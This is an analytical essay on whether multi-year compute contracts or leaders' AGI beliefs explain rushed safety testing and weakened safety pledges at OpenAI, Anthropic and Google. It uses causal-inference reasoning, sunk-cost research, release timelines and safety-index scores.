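# Do compute commitments cause aggressive conduct at AI labs, or do they reflect what the labs' leaders believe?

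## The two explanations and how they could be told apart

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the most capable general AI models. Their largest expense is compute, meaning the chips, servers and data-center capacity they need to train models and run them for customers. Over 2025 and 2026, the labs promised to buy or lease compute years ahead, in amounts far above their income at the time. OpenAI had signed about $1 trillion of infrastructure deals when its revenue was about $12 billion a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed 1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*. Anthropic's commitments came to roughly $518 billion over a decade, and it would owe about 80% of that even if it left the capacity unused, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026).

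The same labs work in a hurry. Critics accuse them of cutting safety tests short, releasing models before the safety documents are ready and softening earlier promises. There are two competing explanations for this haste. According to the contract explanation, a lab that owes billions of dollars for compute has to keep the machines busy and its investors confident, so it releases sooner and checks less than it otherwise would. According to the belief explanation, the labs' leaders expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary) within a few years. That expectation gives them a reason to reserve all the compute they can get and a separate reason to move fast, so they would move fast even without a contract. Contracts and haste would then have a common cause and rise together, although neither produces the other.

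If compute commitments make labs hurry, an investor or regulator could slow a lab by changing what it owes, and exit clauses, resale rights and limits on debt would be a kind of safety measure. If the leaders' beliefs are the cause, the same changes would take everyone some effort and leave the labs about as hurried as before.

### What counts as a commitment, and what counts as haste

News reports use the word "commitment" for promises of very different strength. From the softest to the hardest:

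- A spending target is a total that a lab tells investors or the public it plans to spend. It is not a debt, and the lab can revise it in an interview.
- A letter of intent sets out planned terms for a deal that the two sides have not yet concluded. It usually binds neither of them to the deal.
- A cancellable contract binds the lab until it gives notice, sometimes against a fee. The notice period and the fee cap what the lab can lose by leaving.
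- A take-or-pay contract obliges the buyer to pay for an agreed amount whether or not it uses it. Where the minimum runs over a year or longer, the buyer settles a shortfall at the end with a true-up, a payment that makes up the difference.
- A lease gives the lab the use of a building or of particular machines for a fixed term at a rent. It works much like take-or-pay for as long as the lab can neither end it nor sublet.

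The binding obligation is the part of a compute commitment that the buyer must pay under contract, and published totals rarely isolate it. Press totals for Anthropic alone include $475 billion, a Wall Street Journal figure cited in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), as well as $518 billion and $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes that the largest figure mixes firm commitments with potential spending on other terms. Anthropic agreed to spend "at least" $110 billion with Amazon and "up to" $120.5 billion with SpaceX, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Because the first amount is a minimum and the second a maximum, their sum is neither the least nor the most that Anthropic could spend under the two deals.

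Whether a compute commitment can be enforced matters because an unenforceable one adds nothing to the cost of slowing down. Leaders who have staked their reputation or their company's valuation on it may still feel pressure to keep it, but that pressure is different and weaker, and a lab can escape it by issuing a press statement.

Aggressive conduct means observable haste, and its usable indicators are shortened safety testing, releases before the safety documents are ready, weakened safety pledges, and a faster release schedule at the expense of checks. Speed alone does not qualify, because a lab with more compute and better tools may release twice as often and still test each model for as long. Anthropic gives a commercial reason for its pace. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026) reports from the draft prospectus that new models bring in usage and revenue,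 so the company needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. Speed becomes aggressive conduct when checks no longer keep up, and Anthropic concedes that its new models could one day arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Even a good indicator can be disputed. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth AI Safety Level, ASL-4, by the time it had a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 without the full definition. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated, that it had changed the scheme in October 2024, and that the current policy gave capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete responded that the original promise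 also covered "warning sign evaluations", which were still missing. This looks like a modest weakening of the pledge. The timing of the change is at least as informative as its substance, because October 2024 was well before the 2026 agreements with Amazon and SpaceX.

### How beliefs, contracts and conduct connect

Three causal paths carry most of the argument, and two of them are hardly in dispute.

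Leaders' beliefs about the future lead to compute contracts. A lab must book much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) notes, so nobody signs without a forecast. That forecast need not involve AGI, though. Anthropic tells investors that a shortage of compute, not of buyers, limits its growth, and a leader could sign for that reason alone.

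Beliefs can also lead to aggressive conduct. A leader who thinks the first lab to automate AI research will pull away from the rest has a reason to hurry, however much the lab owes for compute. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's prospectus to mean that its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone. This reasoning does not involve the company's data-center bills.

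The disputed link is the one from contracts to conduct. Contracts could lead to aggressive conduct by making delay expensive, by making leaders fear default or the loss of financing, or through the psychology of leaders who have already put a great deal into a plan. More contracts also bring more compute, which speeds up training and makes releases more frequent. This effect should be treated separately because it comes from added capacity rather than pressure, and it becomes aggressive conduct only if labs reduce testing.

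A lab's conduct can also lead to larger compute commitments. A successful launch brings customers, the customers use up compute, and the lab buys more. A researcher who compared totals at the end of such a year would find that the fastest lab had the largest contracts, and might well conclude wrongly that the contracts came before the launch.

Suppliers and lenders add to this, because they choose whom to back. The Decoder reports that Oracle's market value rose by $244 billion when OpenAI announced their deal, and that AMD's shares gained nearly 24% in a day on its own deal with OpenAI. According to *Anthropic OpenAI fight for compute*, OpenAI may ask the chip maker Nvidia to guarantee as much as $250 billion of its debt and would buy Nvidia chips in return. A supplier with that much at stake has good reason to prefer a lab that promises rapid growth. In that case, the lab promises speed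 before it has the contract and gets the contract because of that promise.

Signing a compute commitment may also change what the signer believes. A chief executive who has bound the company to ten years of payments has a strong motive to keep believing that the demand will come, and some experimental evidence, discussed below, supports this. If a leader's optimism in 2026 partly results from what he signed in 2025, researchers can't use it as an independent measure of his beliefs.

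Leaders' beliefs may also affect a lab's conduct through its contracts. A leader who expects AGI soon signs a compute contract, which then makes stopping expensive even when he has doubts. In that case, both explanations are partly true, and the remaining question is how much the lab's conduct would change if the contract changed while the leader's beliefs stayed the same.

Like AGI forecasts, rivalry or a desire for scale for its own sake would make labs both buy compute and hurry. In a passage that appears under the forum post *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, Scott Alexander described OpenAI as sincere about safety but "only insofar as that's compatible with scaling up AI as fast as possible". For most purposes, these causes can be grouped with the belief explanation because they share its main implication, that changing the contract alone would not make labs hurry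 less.

### Why a correlation settles little

Suppose someone scores every lab on the size of its contracts, on how strongly its leaders believe that very capable AI is near, and on how hasty its conduct is. Suppose also that the truth has this form:

conduct = b × contracts + g × belief + other influences

Here b is the effect of contracts on conduct with belief held fixed, and g is the effect of belief with contracts held fixed. The coefficient b is large if the contract explanation is right, whereas b is near zero and g is large if the belief explanation is right.

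Outsiders can see contracts and conduct but not belief. If they fit a straight line through what they see, its slope is the covariance of conduct and contracts (how far the two vary together) divided by the variance of contracts (how far contracts vary from lab to lab). Put the equation for conduct into that ratio and the first term gives b × Var(contracts) / Var(contracts), which is just b. The second term leaves something over. Provided that the other influences have nothing to do with contracts,

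observed slope = b + g × Cov(belief, contracts) / Var(contracts)

Lee (2020), in *Lab Session*, derives the same result for a regression on years of schooling that leaves out a test score. The last term is the omitted variable bias. As the textbook chapter *Omitted Variable Bias* explains, this bias arises whenever the missing factor both is correlated with contracts and influences conduct, and larger samples do not shrink it. There are also too few frontier labs to provide a large sample.

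Suppose contracts have no effect on conduct, so b = 0, but belief does, with g = 0.5. Let belief have a variance of 1, and let contracts equal belief plus unrelated variation with a variance of 0.25. The covariance of belief and contracts is then 1, the variance of contracts is 1.25, and the slope from regressing conduct on contracts is 0 + 0.5 × 1/1.25 = 0.4. If nothing else influenced conduct, the correlation between contracts and conduct would be about 0.89. An analyst would see a strong relationship even though financial pressure from the contracts had no effect on conduct.

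The slope is also 0.4 if only contracts matter (b = 0.4, g = 0) or in a mixed case with b = 0.2 and g = 0.25, so it can't show which of these cases describes the labs. In the mixed case, a one-unit rise in belief raises haste by 0.45, of which 0.25 is direct and 0.2 comes through the extra contracts that the believer signs. A reform that made every contract freely cancellable would remove the 0.2 and leave the 0.25.

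Bias can also hide a real effect. In the formula, g could be negative, because a leader who expects powerful AI soon and thinks it dangerous might test more carefully for that reason. With b = 0.4 and g = −0.5, the observed slope is zero. So a finding that heavily committed labs behave no worse than the others would not rule out that the contracts make labs more aggressive.

Controlling for a measure of leaders' beliefs, such as coded public statements about AGI, would remove only part of the bias. Suppose these statements measure true belief with an error that varies as much as belief itself. In the example where contracts have no effect, adding this measure to the regression lowers their estimated effect only from 0.4 to 0.33. Real statements are probably less accurate, since a chief executive who is raising money has a reason to sound confident whatever he privately thinks.

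Economists who study firms face the same difficulty but have a better way to address it. People who pay more for something usually also value it more, so their later loyalty to it doesn't show that paying more made them loyal. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel 2025) separates the effect of the payment from the buyer's initial opinion by studying mergers in which the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rises between the signing and the closing, the purchase costs the buyer more in dollars, for reasons unrelated to what its chief executive thought of the target. Guenzel compared acquisitions from the same year that had met different market movements after signing. Firms were less likely to sell the acquired business later if the market movement had made the deal more expensive. Going from the lower to the upper quartile of the cost change reduced the rate of such sales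 by 8 to 9%. Guenzel found no such link in deals that fix the price in dollars, where market movements don't change the cost.

This is a natural experiment, an event outside the decision-maker's control that changes one factor and lets researchers measure that factor's effect. The equivalent for AI labs would be a change in what a lab owes, after it has signed, that wasn't caused by a change of mind about AI. Such events are rare, and most of those on record don't fully meet this condition. They are still better evidence than any number of charts that plot contracts against speed.

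### Should money already owed matter to a rational firm?

Economists can object to the contract explanation on the grounds that a bill the lab must pay whatever it does gives it no reason to choose one option over another. Arkes and Blumer (1985) state in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* that only incremental costs, meaning those that depend on the choice, should influence decisions. On this view, a well-run lab with a ten-year bill for compute would decide whether to accept a two-month safety delay as if the bill did not exist.

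The objection is right about the payment but wrong about the delay, which costs a lab more under a take-or-pay contract. Two labs that run the same machines and delay by the same amount lose the same sales. If one pays for compute as it goes, it can stop renting any capacity the delay leaves idle and save that money. A lab with a take-or-pay contract has to keep paying, and can offset this only by putting the idle machines to another use. The rest of the saving it misses is an incremental cost of the delay.

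Let M be the monthly payment, s the share of capacity that the delay idles, r the recovery share (the part of the cost of idle compute that the lab recoups through other uses or resale), and T the length of the delay in months. The pay-as-you-go lab saves M × s × T. The take-or-pay lab recoups M × s × r × T. The difference is what the contract adds to the price of waiting:

extra cost of delay = M × s × (1 − r) × T

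Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab pays $1 billion a month for compute, a two-month stop idles 30% of its capacity, and it recoups half the cost of that idle capacity. The contract then adds $1 billion × 0.3 × 0.5 × 2 = $300 million to the cost of stopping. If the lab can recoup 90%, the addition falls to $60 million. If the stop lasts a week, the addition is about $35 million even at the 50% rate, which is small compared with the lab's compute bill of $12 billion a year. Many of the complaints about rushed launches concern periods of weeks. The formula suggests that contracts should affect a decision to give testers one more week far less than decisions about long halts, especially halts in training.

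The contract explanation depends on s and r, and the labs' own claims to be short of compute count against it. A lab that is short of compute can put any idle chip to other uses, such as serving waiting customers, running other models, or doing safety research, which competes with model development for the same machines, according to The Indian Express. Its recovery share is therefore close to one and the extra cost close to zero. The pressure becomes serious when demand disappoints and the lab is left paying for computers it doesn't need, which Observer names as one side of Anthropic's timing risk. The lab may then struggle to resell the capacity, because a slump that idles its data centers would probably idle its competitors' too. Managers may also hurry before any of this happens, because they fear it will.

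The extra cost of a delay also depends on the type of contract. If the contract sets a minimum over a whole year, a lab can idle its machines in March and catch up by December, and the delay costs nothing extra unless the lab ends up paying a true-up. In a cancellable contract, the notice period and fee limit the extra cost, and under a letter of intent there is none.

One weakness of the comparison is its assumption that the lab could have had the same capacity on a pay-as-you-go basis. At this scale it probably could not, since few suppliers would build for a customer who might leave next month. This makes no difference to the cost of one particular delay, but it matters a lot when asking how labs would behave without long contracts, because those labs would also be smaller.

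Edison's lamp factory, which Arkes and Blumer offer as a model of clear thinking about sunk costs, shows how fixed costs push a rational owner to produce more. The plant was running below capacity, and Edison calculated that making 25% more lamps would add only 2% to his costs. He made them over his associates' objections and sold the surplus in Europe for less than the full cost of production but far more than the added cost. He based the decision on the low cost of using the plant's spare capacity, not on the money already spent on it. Similarly, once a lab's compute bill is fixed under a take-or-pay contract, one more training run or product takes effort but adds little to the lab's costs.

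Fear of default, or of losing access to finance, works differently. A lab whose obligations exceed its income has to keep raising money, and investors pay for growth. A delayed release may then cost far more than the idle machines if it spoils a funding round or brings the lab closer to a payment it cannot make. The formula misses this because the effect is abrupt. A delay is harmless while the lab has cash to spare but very costly when it has almost run out. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that people often have rational grounds for responding to past spending, including financial constraints and reputation. Both grounds apply to a founder who told investors that the capacity would pay for itself by a certain date.

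### Escalation of commitment

A lab's leaders might also respond irrationally to what they have already spent. Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it. In the founding experiment, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play managers deciding on a corporate investment. Students who felt responsible for an earlier choice that had gone badly then invested more in it than students whose earlier choice had succeeded.

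Arkes and Blumer added simpler tests of whether money already spent affects people's decisions. They sold theater season tickets at full price or at one of two discounts, assigned at random. Over the first half of the season, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. The difference was no longer significant in the second half. In a questionnaire, they asked people to imagine running an airline that was developing a plane invisible to radar, just as a rival began to sell a better one. When 90% of the budget had been spent, 41 of 48 respondents wanted to spend the rest, but only 10 of 60 wanted to start the project when nothing had been spent. Students who had taken economics courses did no better than other students on a similar question about two ski trips.

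Arkes and Blumer also asked new groups for the odds that the plane would succeed financially. The estimate was 41 out of 100 among people told that the company had already spent the money, and 34 among people told that it hadn't. The gap is small, and Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism led people to continue or followed from the decision to continue. Still, the result gives some support to the idea that committing to something raises belief in it. If it does, lab leaders' forecasts would be partly an effect of their compute contracts.

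Staw's result has held up poorly in replications. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment with 365 participants and found no escalation; people put more money into the more promising projects. The replication atlas FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists that failure beside one mixed result, and a preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), reports "partial support". Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found the usual bias when the stakes were hypothetical, but when participants could gain or lose real money, they were less likely to go on the more they had already invested. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, did find evidence for the bias. They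 let people swap a lottery they had earned by working for one that was plainly better, and 23% refused.

The best evidence comes from chief executives rather than students. Guenzel found that the effect of paying more for an acquisition fell by 30 to 50% once the executive who made the deal left, which suggests that the effect comes more from the person than from the firm. The effect was also stronger in firms with ample access to money than in firms without it. This gives a way to separate two forms of the contract explanation for AI labs, since fear of default should show up in labs that are short of cash and escalation in labs that have plenty.

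These studies all test whether people persist with a project, not whether they rush it or skip checks. A leader who is escalating a commitment might sign another data-center contract and still let the safety team take its time. Most of the experiments also deal with money already spent, while much of what a lab owes under a ten-year contract is still to come. An economist treats the two alike if the lab can't get out of the contract, but nobody has shown that people escalate in the same way over money they still owe. Escalation is therefore a plausible contributor, but it supports the contract explanation less strongly than the money a lab loses when its machines sit idle.

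### What to look for

The two explanations part company in four kinds of situation. In each there is also a way for the evidence to mislead.

| Situation | If contracts drive the haste | If beliefs drive both | What can blur the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the large contracts | Little haste while the lab pays as it goes, more after it signs | Haste wherever leaders expect AGI soon or fear a rival, contracts or not | A lab may hurry in order to win contracts that it is already negotiating |
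| Across labs | Among leaders with similar beliefs, haste rises with binding obligations relative to income | Haste follows leaders' expectations, and lightly committed labs hurry too | There are few labs, and public statements are a poor measure of belief |
| When obligations change | Haste eases after a cancellation, a softer contract or a new chance to resell, and grows when terms harden | Conduct stays the same unless the forecast has changed as well | Labs often cut their obligations because their forecast has changed |
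| When a safety problem calls for a stop | The lab resists or shortens the stop, the more so the more capacity would idle and the less it could recoup | The stop depends on how serious leaders think the danger is, and a heavily committed lab can make a long one | A stop that leaves paying customers connected may idle very little |

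## Rushed launches before the large contracts and at labs without them

If its contracts make OpenAI hurry, the company should have hurried less before it signed them. Its large commitments began in 2025. In January it announced Stargate, a plan to build data centers with SoftBank, Oracle and other partners. In March it signed a five-year deal worth up to $11.9 billion with the cloud company CoreWeave. The far larger deals with Oracle, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom came between the summer and October, and they account for most of the $1 trillion total mentioned above. Any launches OpenAI rushed in 2023 and 2024 therefore came before these commitments, while the spring of 2025 is a borderline case.

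### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. The model was its first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. In July the Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed these evaluations into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, told the paper that members of the safety team had felt pressure to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and that the company had sent out invitations to the launch party before testing began.

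OpenAI disputed the judgment more than the facts. A member of its preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed that the team had a single week for the tests and called the timing "squeezed", but said it was long enough to finish them. The team had rehearsed beforehand and arranged for human evaluators in several cities. A spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", that it had held back some multimedia features for more safety work, and that it would allow more time in future. The company also pointed to more than 70 outside experts who had helped assess the model's risks.

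According to the defense of the launch, the preparedness team warned the leadership in April that time would be tight, and the two sides agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback was a real safeguard, but it also means that the leaders were prepared to change the model but preferred not to move the date. The safety documentation, OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), is dated August 8, 87 days after the launch.

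Nobody has publicly explained why the launch had to happen in mid-May. Google's annual developer conference opened on May 14, the day after OpenAI presented GPT-4o. Rivalry therefore seems a more natural explanation than data-center bills, though the timing may be a coincidence. By the formula given earlier, a week's delay adds little to the cost of idle compute, even under a strict take-or-pay contract.

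### The compute that the Superalignment team never got

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, the company disbanded the team of about 25 people after both its leaders resigned.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people who knew the team's work, all of whom said it never received close to 20%. They said that OpenAI routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between the quarterly budget rounds, that the head of research passed on the refusals, and that the chief technology officer was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. After Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, publicly complained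 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, thanked him and wrote that safety work had to keep pace with each new model.

Some of this may be a dispute about accounting, because the promise was vague. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If the bulk was due in the fourth year, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team, though the team could no longer receive the compute. The sources also disagreed about the cause. Five said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, voted as a board member to fire Altman and then lost his influence. Another said the team had trouble getting compute from the start.

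This counts as a weakened safety pledge, and OpenAI had not yet signed a large contract. The mechanism also differs from the one in the contract explanation. A take-or-pay contract creates pressure when machines would otherwise stand idle, but in 2023 and 2024 OpenAI had too few machines, and the safety team lost out to other uses of the scarce chips. More compute would, if anything, have made the promise easier to keep, because 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is a fixed amount, and each new deal makes it a smaller share of the total.

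### From months to days

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to evaluate its newest models from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people, some of them employees and some outside testers. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarized the story. According to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a repost of ZDNET's account, testers had six months to review GPT-4 before its 2023 release and found worrying capabilities only after two months. Some had less than a week to test o3, which OpenAI was about to release, and one person testing it called the change "reckless".

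The testers also complained about which versions of the models were tested. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had promised to fine-tune its models for misuse tests but had done so only with older, weaker ones. Fine-tuning here means training a copy of the model further on, say, biology to find out how dangerous it could become. Some tests used "checkpoints", unfinished versions that OpenAI went on developing. OpenAI answered that these were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

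OpenAI's defense is partly convincing. A lab that automates its tests can learn more in a week than it used to, and a model that builds on an earlier one needs less work than a new kind of model. But both points offer little reassurance about a danger that human testers took two months to find in GPT-4.

Eight people close to the work said OpenAI rushed because it wanted to keep up with competitors, and they didn't mention money owed for compute. The Decoder lists the competitors as Meta, Google and xAI, and ZDNET adds the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Testers may not know what the finance department worries about, so their silence on contracts is weak evidence that the contracts played no part.

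Reported testing time fell from about six months for GPT-4 to one week for GPT-4o and under a week for o3. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the week for GPT-4o refers to one set of evaluations and the six months to outside review in general. Even so, most of the reported fall had happened by May 2024, eight months before Stargate. That is the best evidence that OpenAI didn't need the large contracts in order to hurry. Since testing already took about a week, the 2025 deals could shorten it by a few days at most, so testing time would barely change even if the deals did raise the pressure.

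### What Altman said he believed

For the belief explanation to hold, labs must have rushed before the contracts, and their leaders must have held a belief that justified both moving fast and buying compute. Altman's February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which set out his thinking, justifies only one of the two.

The essay left open when AGI would arrive. It could come soon or in the distant future, Altman wrote. What he expressed was a preference, for AGI to arrive early and then improve slowly. His argument had three steps:

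- A slow takeoff, meaning a gradual climb from the first AGI to much more powerful successors, is safer because it gives researchers time to solve safety problems by trial and society time to adapt.
- Takeoff is likely to be fast if there is a large "compute overhang", a stock of chips far beyond what AI systems have so far put to use, because a new discovery could then run on all of them at once.
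- Chips become cheaper and more plentiful every year, so the overhang will be smaller if AGI arrives early.

A leader who accepts this argument has a reason to hurry, but also a reason not to enlarge the world's supply of chips. Yet in February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion to make more chips. Lovely, in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, pointed out the contradiction. He doubted that Altman would raise anywhere near that sum, but calculated that 1% of it would nearly double a year's worldwide spending on chip-making equipment. Reports of Altman's chip plans in the Middle East had already appeared in late 2023.

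A defender could reply that an overhang consists of unused chips, so a lab that builds more and uses them immediately doesn't add to it. That argument works for one lab's data centers but less well for a plan to expand the whole industry's output, since nobody could guarantee that every chip would be in use when a breakthrough came.

The belief that Altman professed in 2023 can't be the common cause of OpenAI's haste and its demand for compute, because it favors one and warns against the other. Perhaps he changed his mind, or the essay rationalized what he already wanted to do, or the real motive was rivalry or scale for its own sake, which the previous section grouped with belief. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an early critique, compared the essay to an oil company's assurance that it will do everything right at some unspecified later date. The critique suggested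 that even if OpenAI was sincere, its financial interests might bias it toward waiting for a final proof of danger that never comes.

The chip plans show that Altman wanted compute on an enormous scale at least a year before OpenAI owed anyone for it. The 2025 contracts therefore carried out an existing ambition, though they may have strengthened it since.

### Microsoft's money

Supporters of the contract explanation can object that OpenAI was under financial pressure throughout these years. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and announced a much larger, multiyear investment in January 2023, which press reports put at $10 billion. It was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and released GPT-4 that March. Microsoft wanted products to sell, and OpenAI could not have trained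 its next model without Microsoft's machines.

This objection is serious, and it limits what the timing can prove. OpenAI didn't have the large contracts before 2025, but it still depended on outside capital. The rush to launch GPT-4o is therefore compatible with a broader claim, that a lab dependent on outside money hurries to please its funders.

The rushed launch of GPT-4o is harder to reconcile with the narrower claim that fixed payments cause aggressive conduct. Microsoft took a share of OpenAI's future profits in return for its capital, and the published terms don't describe ten years of payments that OpenAI would owe whether or not it had customers. A month's delay to GPT-4o might have annoyed Microsoft, but there is no sign that it would have brought OpenAI closer to default. The sources for these episodes don't mention any demands from Microsoft either, although Microsoft could have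 pressed for a launch date that was "set by OpenAI's leaders".

OpenAI may have rushed GPT-4o partly to win the compute deals it signed a year later, since Altman was already looking for money for chips in 2023 and 2024. If so, the terms of those deals would matter less than OpenAI's wish to get them, and a regulator who softened the terms afterwards would not change that wish.

### Labs that pay from their own profits

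Google and Meta are a test of this broader claim because both fund most of their AI compute from advertising profits. They also borrow and lease, but neither needs a successful AI model to pay next year's bills. If labs rush because they owe more than they earn, these two should rush less than the others.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to paying subscribers on March 25, 2025, and published the model card, the document that reports safety results, only about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that the card would accompany general availability, but subscribers were already using the model. The delay was far shorter than the 87 days that OpenAI took for GPT-4o, and a late card doesn't prove that the tests were also late. Still, it is one of the indicators of haste defined earlier, and Google had no need to reassure lenders.

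The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the broadest comparison of the labs. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a company survey, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. On a scale from 0 to 4.3, Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind (Google's AI lab) with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. DeepSeek and Mistral, which spend much less on compute than the leaders, failed with 0.47 and 0.33.

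These scores are the opposite of what we would expect under the contract explanation. The two labs that depend most on outside compute contracts score higher than the two that fund their own compute, and the labs that spend little score lowest. But the same pattern would also appear if contracts lowered the scores and something else raised them by more. Anthropic's founders built the company around the idea that AI is dangerous, which gives them a reason to test more regardless of what they owe, and this is the negative *g* in the earlier equation.

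The Index also scores labs on published policies, whistleblower protection and research rather than on haste, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that it has to take the companies' official reports as truthful. The area closest to haste is risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests and outside testing before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C+ in that area and Meta a D+, but none of its six indicators measures how many days a lab spends on testing.

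The finding on broken promises is more useful because it concerns conduct directly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold, and some now made a pause depend on what competitors do. Only two of the four finance themselves largely through outside investors and long compute contracts, so the retreat needs a cause that all four share, such as rivalry or a common expectation about where AI is heading. Anthropic's policy change also has its own history, which a later section covers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the seven graders, said that "the capabilities race has become more extreme" and that companies had backed away from releasing only what they could make safe.

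The experts also found that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct. Executives' statements may therefore be an unreliable measure of what they believe.

### Release dates before and after autumn 2025

A faster release schedule is easier to measure than a shortened test. The table dates each flagship model from the day the lab began releasing it to ordinary customers. For each lab, the gap between releases that was under way when OpenAI signed its autumn 2025 deals counts as "before", because the lab had already started work on the next model.

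| Lab | Releases up to November 2025 | Average gap | Later releases | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (Feb 27, 2025), o3 (Apr 16), GPT-5 (Aug 7), GPT-5.1 (Nov 12) | 86 days | GPT-5.2 (Dec 11, 2025), GPT-5.4 (Mar 5, 2026), GPT-5.5 (Apr 23), GPT-5.6 (Jul 9), GPT-6 Astra (Sep 3), GPT-6.2 Astra (Nov 17) | 62 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 24, 2025), Opus 4 (May 22), Opus 4.1 (Aug 5), Opus 4.5 (Nov 24) | 91 days | Opus 4.6 (Feb 5, 2026), Fable 5 (Jun 9), Fable 5.1 (Sep 1), Fable 5.2 (Nov 9) | 88 days |
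| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro (Feb 5, 2025), 2.5 Pro (Mar 25), 3 Pro (Nov 18) | 143 days | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 19, 2026), 4 Argon (mid-October), 4 Carbon (Nov 10) | 119 days |

The newest entries are GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 and Carbon. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026) reported Astra's release on November 17. The Fable 5.2 entry is based on *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Carbon for developers, businesses and consumers on November 10. Anthropic's row leaves out the Opus models from April 2026 on because the company by then had a stronger line, called Mythos in its restricted version and Fable in its public one.

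OpenAI signed the biggest deals in 2025, and its average gap fell by 24 days, or 28%, which fits the contract explanation. But Google's average gap also fell by 24 days, or 17%, without any comparable debt to suppliers. If OpenAI's gap would have fallen as much as Google's without the deals, then the deals had no effect when the change is measured in days, and shortened the gap by about a tenth when it is measured proportionally. Anthropic's average gap hardly changed.

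None of these differences is large compared with the ordinary variation. OpenAI's three earlier gaps were 48, 113 and 97 days, an average of 86, and its six later ones ranged from 29 to 84. If nothing changed in autumn 2025 and the nine gaps fell in a random order, the first three would average 86 days or more about 12% of the time (in 10 of the 84 ways to pick three gaps from nine).

The averages also depend on which models count as flagships. An average gap is calculated from only the first date, the last date and the number of releases in between, so one disputed model can change the result. OpenAI sold o3 as a separate reasoning model, and excluding it raises the company's earlier average from 86 days to 129, which makes the speed-up look large. If Carbon is a stronger version of Argon and not a separate flagship, Google's later average rises to about 165 days, which means Google slowed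 down. Adding two of the omitted Opus models would cut Anthropic's later average from 88 days to 58.

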